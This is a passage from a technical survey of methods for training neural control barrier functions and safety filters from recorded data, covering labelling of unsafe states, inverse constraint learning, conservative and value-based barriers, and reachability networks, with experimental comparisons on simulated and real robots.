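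The layer becomes hard to fill as the number of state variables grows. For this reason, Yang and Sibai (2025) say in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* that uniform sampling near the boundary is often inefficient. ROCBF, a later method from the same group as Robey, avoids the extra samples by treating the outermost demonstrated states as unsafe. It finds them by counting how often each state appears among the nearest neighbours of other states, since states at the edge of the data seldom appear. When Yang and Sibai tried this on an inverted pendulum, it also flagged states near the goal as outermost, though they were in the middle of the data. With a robot that had to go around an obstacle, the resulting filter prevented every collision, but only 9.8% of runs reached the goal.

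### Why "not yet failed" is not "safe"

Logs that contain crashes supply real unsafe samples, but only the crash can be labelled with certainty. In the states just before it, the crash may already be unavoidable even though no collision has happened yet, as with the car 9 m from the wall at 10 m/s. The states well before it may have been safe until the driver made a mistake.

So and colleagues list how earlier papers chose their safe states. Some used the initial states of the runs, some assumed a safe set was available without explaining how to find one, and one ran the nominal policy for a fixed number of steps. To apply the last method to the car, suppose the nominal policy coasts at constant speed, and a state counts as safe if the car does not reach the wall within one second. The method then labels a state safe when d ≥ v, whereas the states that are actually safe are those with d ≥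 v²/10.

| Speed | Distance the label requires | Distance the car needs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5 m | 2.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 10 m |
| 20 m/s | 20 m | 40 m |

The safe set is too small below 10 m/s, so the driver may have to brake earlier than necessary, and too large above that speed, so no valid barrier can fit the labels. A three-second rollout raises the crossover to 30 m/s, but it also requires 15 m of clearance at 5 m/s, which is six times the stopping distance.

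Labelling a fixed number of steps before each crash as unsafe has the same fault, because the right number depends on speed. If a car approaches an obstacle at constant speed v and its maximum braking deceleration is a, braking can no longer prevent the crash in the last v/(2a) seconds. With a = 5 m/s², that is one second at 10 m/s and two seconds at 20 m/s.

One can also leave the doubtful states out. In one of their tests, Tabbara and Sibai label positions inside the obstacle unsafe and positions at least 3 units away from it safe, and they discard everything in between. This avoids false labels, but the training data then contain no labels to fix the boundary within the gap, where a filter intervenes most.

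### Filling in missing labels

In *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025) keep the states whose safety is uncertain and label them during training. When a run ends in a collision, they put the collision state in the unsafe set and leave the nine states before it unlabelled at first. Those nine states cover 1.8 seconds of motion in their simulations and 1.35 seconds on their robot.

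The labelling rule follows from the definition of a control-invariant set, by which a state is safe if some action leads from it into the safe region. But an untrained or partly trained h may be wrong about the next state, especially if the data contain nothing like it. The rule therefore labels a state safe only if some action leads to a next state that has positive h and resembles the training data. All other states are labelled unsafe. A second network, the actor, outputs the action that raises h the most while keeping to states that resemble the training data, so training has to check only one action per state. Labelling begins after the first tenth of training, when h is partly trained.

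Yu and colleagues decide whether a state is familiar by training two classifiers that share all layers except the last. One accepts a state as safe if its score exceeds 0.1, and the other only if its score exceeds 0.9. A next state passes when both accept it. This measures the classifiers' confidence, which is not quite the same as how much data lies nearby, because neural networks can be confident about inputs far from their training data.

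To collect data for the robot test, someone drove a wheeled robot by hand among pedestrians for 40 minutes, 25 of which were failures. The trained system then completed 28 of 30 runs, against 26 for the better of two standard navigation packages and 14 for an ordinary neural CBF. The lead over the ordinary neural CBF has more than one cause. The ordinary version applied the barrier condition to the human driver's actions, which can penalise a correct barrier, while Yu and colleagues applied it to the actor's. When they switched off only the familiarity check in simulation, training became noticeably slower. All the robot's failures came from pedestrians who moved in ways absent from the data.

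This robot sampled a set of actions instead of solving a CBF-QP. It discarded any that led to a negative h or an unfamiliar state, then took the remaining action that best served the goal. If none remained, the program returned an error, so a separate component would have to decide what the robot does next.

### When nobody can specify the failure set

Demonstrations can also show what to avoid. If experts always go around an area that lies on the direct route to the goal, the area is probably forbidden. Inverse constraint learning automates this inference. Given a known task, safe demonstrations and a simulator, it looks for the constraint that explains why the experts did not take the route that would otherwise be best.

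Yang and Sibai use such a constraint to label data for a neural CBF. They assume that the system's dynamics are known and that there is a reference controller that does the task but ignores safety. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Run the reference controller with a filter based on the current constraint, and record the states it visits.
2. Train a constraint function to output +1 at those states and −1 at the states the experts visited.

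The constraint function's value drifts towards +1 at states that the filtered controller enters but the experts avoid, so the filter starts to avoid those states in the next round. After the last round, Yang and Sibai run the unfiltered reference controller and label each state it visits unsafe if the constraint function exceeds a threshold δ. They then train the barrier on these labels with the ordinary hinge loss. The table compares this barrier with one trained on the same kind of runs but with true labels.

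| Task | Inferred labels: collisions / goal reached | True labels: collisions / goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop at once | 0% / 80.6% | 0% / 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% / 99.8% | 0.6% / 99.4% |
| Car with fixed speed | 1.8% / 97.6% | 0.3% / 99.6% |
| Planar quadrotor | 17.1% / 77.2% | 1.5% / 98.0% |

The inferred labels work almost as well as the true ones for systems with two or three state variables, but not for the quadrotor, which has six. Part of that gap arises because, to save time, the filter inside the loop searched a grid of actions and the barrier was trained only once, at the end. Training the barrier in every round reduced the quadrotor's collisions to 9.3% and took about a quarter longer.

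The threshold δ is a weak point of the method because its best value ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 between tasks, and a poor choice can make the filter work badly. Yang and Sibai suggest trying several values on validation runs. But counting collisions in those runs requires a way to recognise them, and the method was meant for cases where that is hard to specify. The algorithm also does not account for why an expert avoided a state. If experts leave the reference route out of habit, the places they skip become part of the constraint. For the robot that rounds an obstacle, the learned constraint covered both the obstacle and the open space far from it, where no expert had reason to go.

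### The inferred constraint depends on the demonstrator's machine

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that inverse constraint learning recovers the backward reachable tube, the set of all states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than only the failure set. If drivers avoid a tree, for example, the learned constraint includes the states from which they can no longer avoid hitting it, as well as the tree's position.

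The core of the proof is that an expert who never hits the tree also never enters a state from which hitting it is unavoidable. Anyone who avoids all those states also avoids the tree, because the tree is among them. The rules "avoid the tree" and "avoid every state that leads inevitably to the tree" therefore permit exactly the same behaviour, and no number of safe demonstrations is enough to distinguish them. Qadri and colleagues then show that an idealised version of the algorithm returns the larger set, made up of all the states that lead inevitably to the tree. This version assumes exact optimisation and an expert that acts as randomly as the task and the constraint allow. Roughly speaking, such an expert eventually visits every state that is safe to visit, so only the states in that set remain unvisited.

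This result helps when training a barrier for the same machine, because the complement of the inferred set is the maximal safe set, which is the ideal set of states to label safe. It also explains why Yang and Sibai can use the constraint to label data. In practice, however, the inferred set also contains safe states, because real experts are neither random nor exhaustive.

A constraint inferred from one machine's demonstrations can be wrong for another machine. If the demonstrations come from drivers of a car that brakes at 5 m/s², the inferred boundary at 20 m/s lies 40 m from the wall. A loaded truck that can brake at only 2.5 m/s² needs 80 m to stop from that speed, so the constraint labels it safe at 60 m even though it can no longer avoid a crash. For a car that brakes at 10 m/s², the same constraint is too strict, because that car needs only 20 m. The algorithm learns the boundary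 for the demonstrators' car rather than the position of the wall, which would apply to all three vehicles.

All the methods so far need actions, either recorded in the log or supplied by a model or controller. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) trains the barrier without action labels or safety labels, while an agent learns to imitate recorded states. The agent has to practise during training, so the method does not suit settings where practice is dangerous.

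### How a filter leaves its own training data

Correct labels are not enough, because the logs cover only states that the system visited under the controllers that produced them. Once the filter starts to replace actions, the system follows new trajectories and reaches states outside the logs. The network still outputs a value for these states, but no sample has constrained it.

The CBF-QP makes this worse because it corrects an action by moving it in the direction that raises h fastest. The dangerous error is to overestimate h outside the data, since the gradient then points into the unfamiliar area and the correction steers the system there, whereas an underestimate steers it away.

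The usual remedy is to run the filter, label the states it visits, and retrain it, repeating these steps until it visits the same kinds of states it was trained on. Tabbara and Sibai point out that statistical guarantees can then apply, since the states in training and operation come from the same distribution. But each cycle runs a partly trained filter on the machine, and some of those runs may end in the failures the filter should prevent. When the dataset is fixed, the alternative is to make the filter avoid unfamiliar states as well as unsafe ones.

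### In-distribution barrier functions

In 2023, Castañeda and colleagues proposed treating every unfamiliar state as unsafe. Their in-distribution barrier function (iDBF) needs only safe demonstrations. As Tabbara and Sibai describe it, training starts with behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to the demonstrators' actions and gives a probability density for any action at any state. At each demonstrated state, the algorithm draws random actions and keeps those whose density falls below a threshold p. It simulates one step with each and labels the resulting states unsafe. It then trains the barrier function with an ordinary barrier loss.

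This method places artificial unsafe samples where an unusual action would lead, so it does not need to fill a whole layer around the data. It works less well where demonstrations lie close together. In Tabbara and Sibai's 2D navigation test, the dataset contains 2,000 trajectories and one random action moves the robot at most 0.3 units along each axis, so a state labelled unsafe often lies on another trajectory, where it counts as safe. Yang and Sibai found the same conflict in their low-dimensional tasks and expect it to matter less when the state has many variables.

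The threshold p is hard to set. If it is too high, the algorithm labels so many states unsafe that the network may output the same value for every state. Tabbara and Sibai tested the extreme case, in which every state reached by a random action counts as unsafe. In a swimming-robot simulation, the average safety cost rose from 1.49 without a filter to between 6.6 and 6.9 with one. These poor results all come from papers that propose a competing method, and the original algorithm may do better if tuned by someone who is not promoting an alternative.

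### Conservative barrier functions

Tabbara and Sibai avoid hard labels for unfamiliar states and only push their values down. The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, a method for training agents from fixed data that lowers the predicted reward of actions the data do not contain. The added loss term is

w_c · average over safe x of [T ln Σ_v exp(h(x_v)/T)]

Here v runs over randomly drawn actions, x_v is the state that a learned dynamics model predicts one step after x under action v, w_c is a weight and T is a temperature. The expression in brackets is a soft maximum, which is close to the largest h(x_v) and gets closer as T shrinks. Minimizing it mostly lowers the highest values. For example, if two predicted states have h = 2 and h = 1 and T = 0.7, 81% of the gradient goes to the higher one.

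The term lowers the value of every state within one random step of the data, including familiar ones. The sum over safe samples brings only the familiar states' values back up. Unfamiliar states therefore get lower values than familiar ones, without any contradictory labels.

Conservative Q-learning also subtracts the value of the recorded action. Copying this directly lets training reduce the term by raising h at the recorded next state, instead of lowering h elsewhere as intended. Tabbara and Sibai therefore block the gradient through the subtracted value. In their vision-based test, average collisions were 1.3% with the gradient blocked and 46.7% without blocking.

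The experiments compare the filter with an ordinary neural CBF and iDBF in four simulated tasks. In the vision-based task, the robot sees only an overhead image. Swimmer and Hopper are robots that should move fast but stay under a speed limit. The table gives averages over several nominal controllers.

| Task and measure | No filter | Ordinary neural CBF | iDBF | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
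| 2D navigation: collisions | 14.1% | 0% | 34.5% | 0% |
| 2D navigation: goal reached | 94.9% | 93.5% | 5.8% | 93.1% |
| Vision-based: collisions | 29.0% | 14.0% | 34.7% | 1.3% |
| Vision-based: goal reached | 95.0% | 60.0% | 96.0% | 79.3% |
| Swimmer: cost | 1.49 | 2.34 | 5.1 | 0.59 |
| Swimmer: reward | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Hopper: cost | 0.74 | 0.39 | 2.23 | 0.31 |
| Hopper: reward | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

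The conservative term makes no difference in 2D navigation, because the ordinary filter already prevents every collision, but it helps in the harder tasks. Swimmer is the clearest example of the risk from distribution shift, because the ordinary filter made the system less safe than having no filter. Tabbara and Sibai suggest that filtering moves Swimmer further from its data than it moves Hopper, where the ordinary filter did help.

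The vision-based averages are not directly comparable, because the unfiltered average covers two cloned controllers, while the filtered averages include a third, which steers straight for the goal and is harder to keep safe. For the two cloned controllers alone, the collision rate falls from 29% without a filter to 11% with the ordinary filter and zero with the conservative one. The shares of runs that reach the goal are 95%, 73% and 90%, respectively. A run can reach the goal and still count as a collision, which is how iDBF gets high values for both. Each pair of controller and filter had only 50 runs, so a true collision rate of 2 or 3% could easily go unnoticed.

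A cost of 1 stands for 20 time steps above the speed limit in an episode, and anything below 1 counts as safe. Swimmer's cost of 0.59 therefore counts as safe, even though it breaks the limit in about 12 steps per episode. A valid barrier would allow none if the robot started inside the barrier's safe region. The labels may partly explain these violations, since Tabbara and Sibai label every state under the speed limit safe, even if the robot is about to exceed it. They also chose the best settings for each trained barrier in these two tasks, so someone else's first attempt would probably do worse.

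FISOR, a 2024 method for learning safe policies from fixed data, is a useful comparison because it does not use a filter. It estimates the set of states from which the system can stay safe, then trains a policy to earn reward within that set. In Swimmer, it reached a cost of 0.01, lower than any filtered controller, but its reward was −0.08, so it hardly swam. A nominal controller cloned from only the safe trajectories had a cost of 0.12 and a reward of 0.43 by itself, and adding the conservative filter changed these to 0.03 and 0.45. In Hopper, the same kind of clone had a cost of 0.03 by itself, and adding the filter brought no improvement. Much of the safety in the best results therefore comes from discarding the unsafe trajectories before cloning, which is far simpler than training a barrier.

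Tabbara and Sibai state that their method does not guarantee that the system stays safe or avoids unfamiliar states. The results also depend on which nominal controller the filter supervises. A valid barrier keeps the system safe whatever the nominal controller does, so this dependence is a sign that the trained barriers violate the barrier condition somewhere.

### V-OCBF: passing safety values back along the data

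*V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for safe and unsafe labels. Its method passes the failure margin ℓ backwards along each recorded trajectory. In simplified form, the target for h at a state is the smaller of ℓ at that state and h at the next recorded state. A crash therefore lowers the target for all the states that led up to it, and nobody has to decide how many steps before the crash to label unsafe.

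Applied literally, this rule lowers a state's value when drivers make mistakes after reaching it. Suppose half the drivers who pass through a state brake and never get closer to the wall than 2 m, while the other half coast into it and end with a margin of −1. The state is safe because braking avoids the wall. But a network trained with ordinary squared error learns the average, 0.5, which would be negative if enough drivers had crashed. The correct value is that of the best action, 2. Searching over all possible actions to find the best one would bring back the problem of unfamiliar actions, whose outcomes the data do not show.

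Tayal and colleagues instead use an expectile loss, a squared error weighted by τ where the target lies above the current h and by 1 − τ where it lies below. In the example, the network settles at 1.7 with τ = 0.9 and at 1.97 with τ = 0.99. As τ approaches 1, the learned value approaches the best recorded outcome, and training never requires evaluating an action that is missing from the data. This approach assumes that good outcomes come from good actions. If the drivers had all braked and half of them had hit ice, 1.7 would be far too optimistic. Tayal and colleagues therefore limit their argument for favouring the best outcomes to deterministic dynamics, and they prefer the expectile to a plain maximum because it is less sensitive to a single lucky run.

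In the main test of V-OCBF, a car with fixed speed had to avoid a round obstacle. V-OCBF kept 98.3% of episodes safe, compared with 95.8% for FISOR, 93.6% for the conservative barrier, 92.9% for iDBF, 92.5% for the method of Robey and colleagues, and 48.9% for cloning without a filter. V-OCBF also had the lowest violation rates on five simulated robots with speed limits, including Swimmer and Hopper. iDBF performs far better in the car test than in the 2D navigation test of Tabbara and Sibai, which suggests that its ranking depends heavily on the dataset and the implementation. The car dataset also suits V-OCBF because it came from 1,500 runs with uniformly random steering, so nearly every action appears near every state. Human demonstrations cover a much narrower range of actions, and an expectile can only find the best action if it appears in the data.

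V-OCBF needs no dynamics model to train h, but the CBF-QP still needs one to compute ḣ, so Tayal and colleagues train a second network on the same data to model the dynamics. With this learned model in the CBF-QP, 98.3% of episodes were safe, compared with 99.5% with the true dynamics. The share fell to 94.6% when they used the learned model both in the CBF-QP and to train h, because the model then had to predict the effects of actions that the data did not contain.

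The proof that the system stays in the safe region holds only if h and its derivatives are exact. The method also does more to handle unfamiliar actions during training than unfamiliar states in operation. Training evaluates the expectile loss only at recorded states, and no term lowers h elsewhere, so the filter can still steer the system into an area where h is too high.

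## How learned barriers relate to reachability values and safety critics

V-OCBF's training targets approximate the safety value, which Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes on a grid. Reinforcement learning can estimate the same value from experience by training a network called a safety critic. A trained critic can often serve as a candidate barrier, so critics and barriers differ more in how a filter uses them than in their training.

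### The safety value and its Bellman equation

Suppose the system starts at x and a policy chooses every action from then on. The lowest failure margin along the way measures how close the system came to failing, or how badly it failed. The safety value is the best result that any policy can achieve:

V(x) = max over policies of [ min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(x(t)) ]

If V(x) is negative, every policy fails sooner or later. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the maximal safe set.

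For the car, ℓ = d, and the barrier h = d − v²/(2a) is the gap that remains after full braking. Gentler braking would leave the car moving faster at every later moment and bring it closer to the wall, so no policy can leave a larger gap, and the safety value equals h.

Reinforcement learning works with a one-step version of this definition, which *CrossSafe* (2026) states for systems that move in discrete steps. If x′ is the state that follows x under action u, then

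V(x) = min( ℓ(x), max over u of V(x′) )

The lowest margin from state x onward is the smaller of the margin at x and the lowest margin from the next state onward. This is a Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the value of its successor. One could try to train a network by repeatedly moving its output at x towards the smaller of the margin at x and the network's output at the next state.

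The trouble is that the equation has false solutions. If ℓ never drops below −5, then V = −5 everywhere satisfies it, because min(ℓ, −5) = −5. A network that declares every state unsafe would have zero loss. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, removed these solutions with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ) ℓ(x) + γ min( ℓ(x), max over u of V(x′) )

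(This γ is unrelated to the constant in α(h) = γh, which we write as r from here on.) The constant −5 no longer satisfies the equation wherever ℓ is above −5. The update is also now a contraction, meaning that if we apply it to two guesses for V, the results differ by at most γ times as much as the guesses did. This holds because taking a minimum or a maximum cannot widen a gap. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single solution from any starting point. Fisac and colleagues checked the values they learned against analytic and numerical solutions, then trained on simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

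### Discounting overstates safety

*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends now and only the current margin counts. The current margin is never lower than the lowest margin from now on, so averaging it in can only raise the value.

For a car under full braking, the discounted value is the current distance minus the sum of the distances covered in later steps, with the k-th step weighted by γᵏ. The table gives the distance at which this value reaches zero for a car at 10 m/s, with 20 steps per second.

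| Discount factor γ | Distance at which the value is zero |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.4 m |
| 0.99 | 8.7 m |
| 0.999 | 9.9 m |
| 1 (no discount) | 10 m |

With γ = 0.99, the car 9 m from the wall has a value of about +0.3, even though a crash is certain. The horizon depends on the discount per second. At 20 steps per second, a γ of 0.99 halves an event's weight for every 3.5 seconds of delay, and a controller that runs ten times faster needs a γ much closer to 1 to keep the same horizon.

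Designers usually start with a low γ and raise it towards 1 during training. This improves accuracy but weakens the contraction, which makes training less stable. Chen and colleagues instead use one parameter to set how far ahead the training target extends and another to keep the update a contraction. The target is the lowest margin over a random number of future steps, and it includes the network's own estimate at the last step with a probability that shrinks as the number of steps grows. On a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom, this gave more accurate safety boundaries and margins than the one-step equation with γ raised from 0.9 to 0.99. The learned value applies to one walking controller, so a negative value means that the robot will fall under that controller but might not under another.

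A different way to discount multiplies every future margin by e^(−λt), with a rate λ > 0. This doesn't change a margin's sign, but if a system can stay safe forever, its discounted margin approaches zero over time. Choi, Lee and colleagues point out in *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) that the value is therefore zero throughout the safe set. The value still marks the set correctly, but its gradient there is zero, so the constraint in a CBF-QP doesn't restrict the control.

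Researchers are still looking for an operator that is a contraction and does not move the boundary. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes one for a related value function, and in the paper's experiments the zero level sets match those from a Hamilton–Jacobi solver.

### The value of any policy is a barrier

The best policy is hard to find, but a barrier doesn't require it. Take any policy π, and let V^π(x) be the lowest margin that the system meets when it follows π from x. So and colleagues prove that V^π satisfies both barrier conditions. The argument is short:

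1. The minimum includes t = 0, so V^π(x) ≤ ℓ(x). In the failure set ℓ is negative, and therefore V^π is too.
2. As the system follows π, moments drop out of the minimum and no new ones enter. V^π can therefore only stay the same or rise, so its rate of change under the action π(x) is at least zero. Wherever V^π ≥ 0, the bound −α(V^π) is zero or less, so π(x) satisfies the barrier condition for every choice of α.

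Their second theorem concerns the size of the region. The states with V^π ≥ 0 are exactly those from which π stays safe, and a CBF-QP with V^π as its barrier keeps the system within this set under any nominal policy. A filter built from a conservative controller can therefore be applied to an aggressive one, and the combination is safe from at least every state where the conservative controller would be safe. For example, if a driver never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s², the value of this policy is d − v²/5, which is a valid barrier for the car. At 10 m/s, its region begins 20 m from the wall, while the maximal safe set begins at 10 m.

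The second step differentiates V^π, which is not always possible. For example, if a car is heading straight for a pillar that it can pass equally well on either side, the value is the better of the two options and has a kink where they tie. This kink is harmless because the gradient on either side leads to a valid manoeuvre. A tie between two threats is worse because a single action must then satisfy the condition for both gradients.

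Hirsch, Fisac and Herbert (2025) show in *Viscosity CBFs* which functions with kinks still give the full guarantee. At a kink, they test the barrier condition on every smooth function that touches h there from above. When two threats tie, this covers all the slopes between the two gradients. They prove that a continuous function passes this test exactly when it certifies both invariance and a limit on how fast the system approaches the edge. The larger of two such functions also passes, but the smaller may not, which matters below for robots among several obstacles.

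Discounting breaks the proof at a different step. The discount factor is γ = e^(−λΔt), where Δt is the step length and λ is the discount rate per second. In the limit of short steps, the discounted value of π falls at the rate λ(ℓ − V) as the system follows π. At the edge of the region, V is zero but ℓ is usually positive, so the value is still falling and the barrier condition can fail. With λ = 0.2, the edge for a car at 10 m/s is about 8.8 m from the wall, and the value falls there at 1.8 m/s even under full braking.

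The theorem applies to the exact V^π, but training only approximates it, and So and colleagues say that without verification they can't claim their trained network is a barrier.

### Policy neural CBFs

Their method, the policy neural CBF, turns the theorem into a training procedure:

1. Run the policy π from many starting states. For each run, store the first state, the lowest margin along the way and the last state.
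2. Train a network so that its output at the first state matches the smaller of two numbers, the lowest recorded margin and the network's own output at the last state. The second number stands in for everything after the run ended.
3. Use a discounted version of this target at first, to keep the network away from the false constant solutions, and lower the discount rate λ to zero as training goes on.
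4. Put the trained value into a CBF-QP, treat the filtered controller as the new π, and start again.

Training does not require a labeled safe set, which removes the difficulty that So and colleagues found in earlier losses. They also expect it to be more stable than deep reinforcement learning, because it is regression for a fixed policy and does not have to improve the policy at every step.

Step 4 matters because the first region is only as large as the region where the initial π stays safe. So et al. prove that a round of improvement cannot shrink the region, but not that it enlarges it. For the car that brakes at 2.5 m/s², the region would not grow. Outside it h is negative, and a filter on top of this policy raises h only as fast as the barrier condition requires, so h approaches zero without reaching it. h is therefore still negative when the car stops. At a standstill h equals d,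 so d is negative too and the car has hit the wall. In their experiments the region did grow, and on a double integrator it reached almost the full control-invariant set within two rounds. They also found that keeping some discount can help when the initial policy is far from optimal.

They compared the policy neural CBF with an ordinary neural CBF, the adversarially trained barrier of Liu and colleagues, a hand-designed higher-order barrier, a predictive safety filter that plans a trajectory at every step, and sum-of-squares synthesis. On the double integrator, every method kept some region safe, but only the policy neural CBF covered nearly all of the safe states while leaving the nominal policy's actions unchanged in most of them. The gap was wider on a model of a Segway, which had to stay upright and within position limits.

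The largest test used an F-16 model with 16 state variables and three inputs. A separate controller handled the throttle because the model is not control-affine in it. The aircraft had to stay within an altitude band while the nominal policy steered it nose-first toward the ground. The policy neural CBF preserved safety from a visibly larger region than the other methods did. The evidence is a plot of one two-dimensional slice of the state space, with no failure rate, so the test shows that training at this size is feasible but provides little information about the rest of the space.

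In one test, two quadcopters must stay within communication range of each other while avoiding an obstacle that can move faster than they can. Together they have 12 state variables and four inputs, and they have to react well in advance because they respond slowly to commands. The nominal policy flies them in a circle and ignores both constraints. After two rounds of improvement, the share of sampled states from which the filtered system failed was close to zero, 90% lower than with the next best method. So and colleagues repeated the experiment with two real drones and a Boston Dynamics Spot robot as the obstacle, and the filter avoided collisions there too. They list the need for an accurate dynamics model in training as the method's main limitation, although it caused no major problem on the hardware.

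### Switching to a fallback or correcting the action

The oldest way to use a safety value V is as a switch between two policies. The nominal policy runs while V stays above a small threshold, and a fallback policy picks the safest action when V drops below it. Critics usually take an action as a second input and predict the value after that action, so the switch can also test a proposed action before the machine carries it out. The switch doesn't require the gradient of V or the functions f and g, which makes it attractive for systems without a known model.

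The drawback of a switch is that it intervenes late and abruptly, like a filter that enforces Nagumo's inequality only at the edge of the region. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes the motion that switching filters produce as jerky. Running the fallback all the time would be smoother but useless, because the safest policy never allows any loss of safety, even far from the wall.

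A CBF-QP avoids both faults because the term −α(h) permits a gradual approach, but it depends on the gradient of h. As the piecewise-linear network for the car showed, a network can match h closely and still make the filter apply the wrong braking. A switch uses only the value of h, so if the network is accurate to within 5 cm, the switch is off by at most 5 cm, and a slightly higher threshold compensates for the error.

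That robustness holds only if the fallback policy is good. If the fallback follows the gradient of V, as it does in classical reachability, a wrong gradient produces a wrong evasive action when the system is near danger. A fallback policy trained alongside the critic doesn't need the gradient at run time, but it can also make errors. The switch is the safer choice when the critic's gradient is noisy and the fallback is well tested. The CBF-QP is preferable when the model is known, the network is smooth and abrupt interventions would be harmful.

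### Control barrier-value functions

Choi and colleagues wanted a value function with the barrier's tolerance for gradual approach already built in. Their control barrier-value function (CBVF) multiplies future margins by a factor that grows with time:

B(x) = max over policies of [ min over 0 ≤ t ≤ T of e^(rt) ℓ(x(t)) ]

Here T is how long the system has to stay safe, and r ≥ 0 is the rate at which the margin may shrink. The factor is positive, so it never changes the sign of a margin, and the region {B ≥ 0} is the same for every r. With r = 0, B is the ordinary safety value over the period T. With a larger r, B(x) equals the current margin as long as the margin shrinks no faster than e^(−rt).

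By definition, B never exceeds ℓ. It also satisfies the barrier condition with α(B) = rB wherever its gradient exists, under the action limits used to compute it. B depends on the time remaining as well as the state, so its rate of change includes a time derivative. A CBF-QP with the same r and action limits therefore always has a solution at such points and keeps the system in the largest possible safe region, a combination that hand-made barriers rarely offer.

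How gradually this filter intervenes depends on the system's state. The filter can choose among several actions where B equals the current margin, but where B is lower, only the strongest evasive action satisfies the barrier condition, and it does so with equality. The table compares the minimum braking that three filters require of a car travelling at 10 m/s. The last column assumes a horizon T of at least two seconds, the time the car needs to stop.

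| Distance at 10 m/s | Switch at V = 0 | CBF-QP with V, α(h) = h | CBF-QP with B, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | no limit | 0 | no limit |
| 15 m | no limit | 2.5 m/s² | no limit |
| 12.5 m | no limit | 3.75 m/s² | no limit |
| 12 m | no limit | 4 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |

The filter with B does not intervene until about 12.1 m, where it immediately requires full braking. It is less intrusive than the filter with V, but for this car it is hardly smoother than the switch. Computing B with one rate and enforcing a higher one in operation can reduce the required braking somewhat. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) allows the two rates to differ. If the filter enforces a rate of 2 on the function computed with r = 1, the minimum braking required at 12 m drops from 5 to 3.1 m/s².

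In simulations by Choi and colleagues, a double integrator had to reach a target point near the edge of its safe region. It reached the target with r = 0.5, but the filter held it back with r = 0 or 0.2. In a second test, a car with fixed speed steered around an obstacle, and the CBVF filter produced a smoother steering signal than a switch did. A filter with the infinite-horizon value V kept this car safe but never let it reach its goal, because it required the car to be able to stay safe forever. The CBVF filter has a finite horizon, so it had to guarantee safety only until the end of the task.

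The horizon T cannot grow without limit. Suppose a car comes to rest 1 m inside the wall. Its margin stays at −1 while the factor e^(rt) keeps growing, so B falls without bound as T increases. States on the edge of the safe region have B = 0, but with a long horizon, states just outside it have very large negative values, which no network can fit well. Choi and colleagues (2023) list unboundedness, discontinuity and non-unique solutions as drawbacks of an infinite horizon.

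The same conflict arises in reinforcement learning, where a contraction requires later margins to count for less but the barrier condition requires them to count for more. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concluded that no discount value satisfies both requirements and described learning a control barrier function online in this way as an open challenge.

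The 2023 paper avoids the conflict by defining the value over the system's past. It starts from a chosen set of states C and identifies the other states that the system can reach only by way of C. The value discounts each margin by how long ago it occurred, which makes the update a contraction. It also means that the value can fall no faster than e^(−rt) as time moves forward, as a barrier requires. Choi and colleagues prove that every valid barrier with a linear α becomes a value of this kind when cut off at zero. However, the resulting set can have corners through which the system escapes, so they train a network towards a smooth function that lies above the exact value. The designer also has to choose C, and the resulting invariant set still has to avoid the failure set.

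*Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) still uses finite-horizon CBVFs, applying them to robots that have only an estimate of their own state.

### Training a network on reachability solutions

Finding the exact functions requires a grid, which limits the computation to five or six state variables. Several recent methods use reachability theory to produce training targets, then fit a neural network to them.

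Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability Barrier Networks*, do without the grid altogether. The equation that defines a CBVF says that a certain combination of the function, its gradient and the margin must be zero at every state and time. They draw random states and penalise the network by how far this combination is from zero. Their function has the form

B(x, t) = ℓ(x) + (T − t) · n(x, t, r)

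where n is the neural network and T is the end of the horizon. At t = T the second term vanishes, so the function starts from the correct final value and training has to learn only the change before it. The network uses sine activations, which make it smooth everywhere. Because the rate r is one of its inputs, an operator can make the filter bolder or more cautious without training it again.

For a car with three state variables, they could compare the result with a grid solution. The learned and exact safe sets overlapped by 97 to 98% (intersection divided by union), and the network classed about 2% of the points as safe when they were unsafe. They then trained on three cars that had to avoid each other, with nine state variables in all. Training took about seven hours, the same as for an ordinary neural CBF. The table gives each filter's share of wrong predictions when it ran with its CBF-QP,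 for three values of r.

| Barrier for three cars | Classed as safe, but cars collided | Classed as unsafe, but cars stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural CBF | 28.2–30.8% | 1.6–1.8% |
| Reachability network | 0.8–2.2% | 0% |
| Reachability network after correction | 0% | 6.8–16.0% |

The correction subtracts a constant δ from the network's output, chosen from three million simulated runs so that few unsafe states remain above zero. It removed the observed collisions, but at r = 1 the filter then rejected 16% of states unnecessarily. The system can hold an ordinary safety value constant at any level, so raising the threshold gives a smaller region that the system can still stay in. This isn't true of a CBVF with r > 0, because at B = δ even the best available action may let B fall at the rate rδ, so the system can drift out of the reduced region. The correction therefore supports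 a claim about which starting states are safe, but it doesn't restore the barrier condition at the new boundary.

A mobile robot's safe set changes whenever its sensors detect a new obstacle. To handle this, *ORN-CBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2025) uses two networks. Each time the map of the surroundings is updated, a large network, called the hypernetwork, receives the map and outputs the parameters of a small network. The small network represents the barrier for that map, and the filter evaluates it 200 times per second.

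The small network doesn't output the barrier directly. The safety value can never exceed the failure margin, so they write

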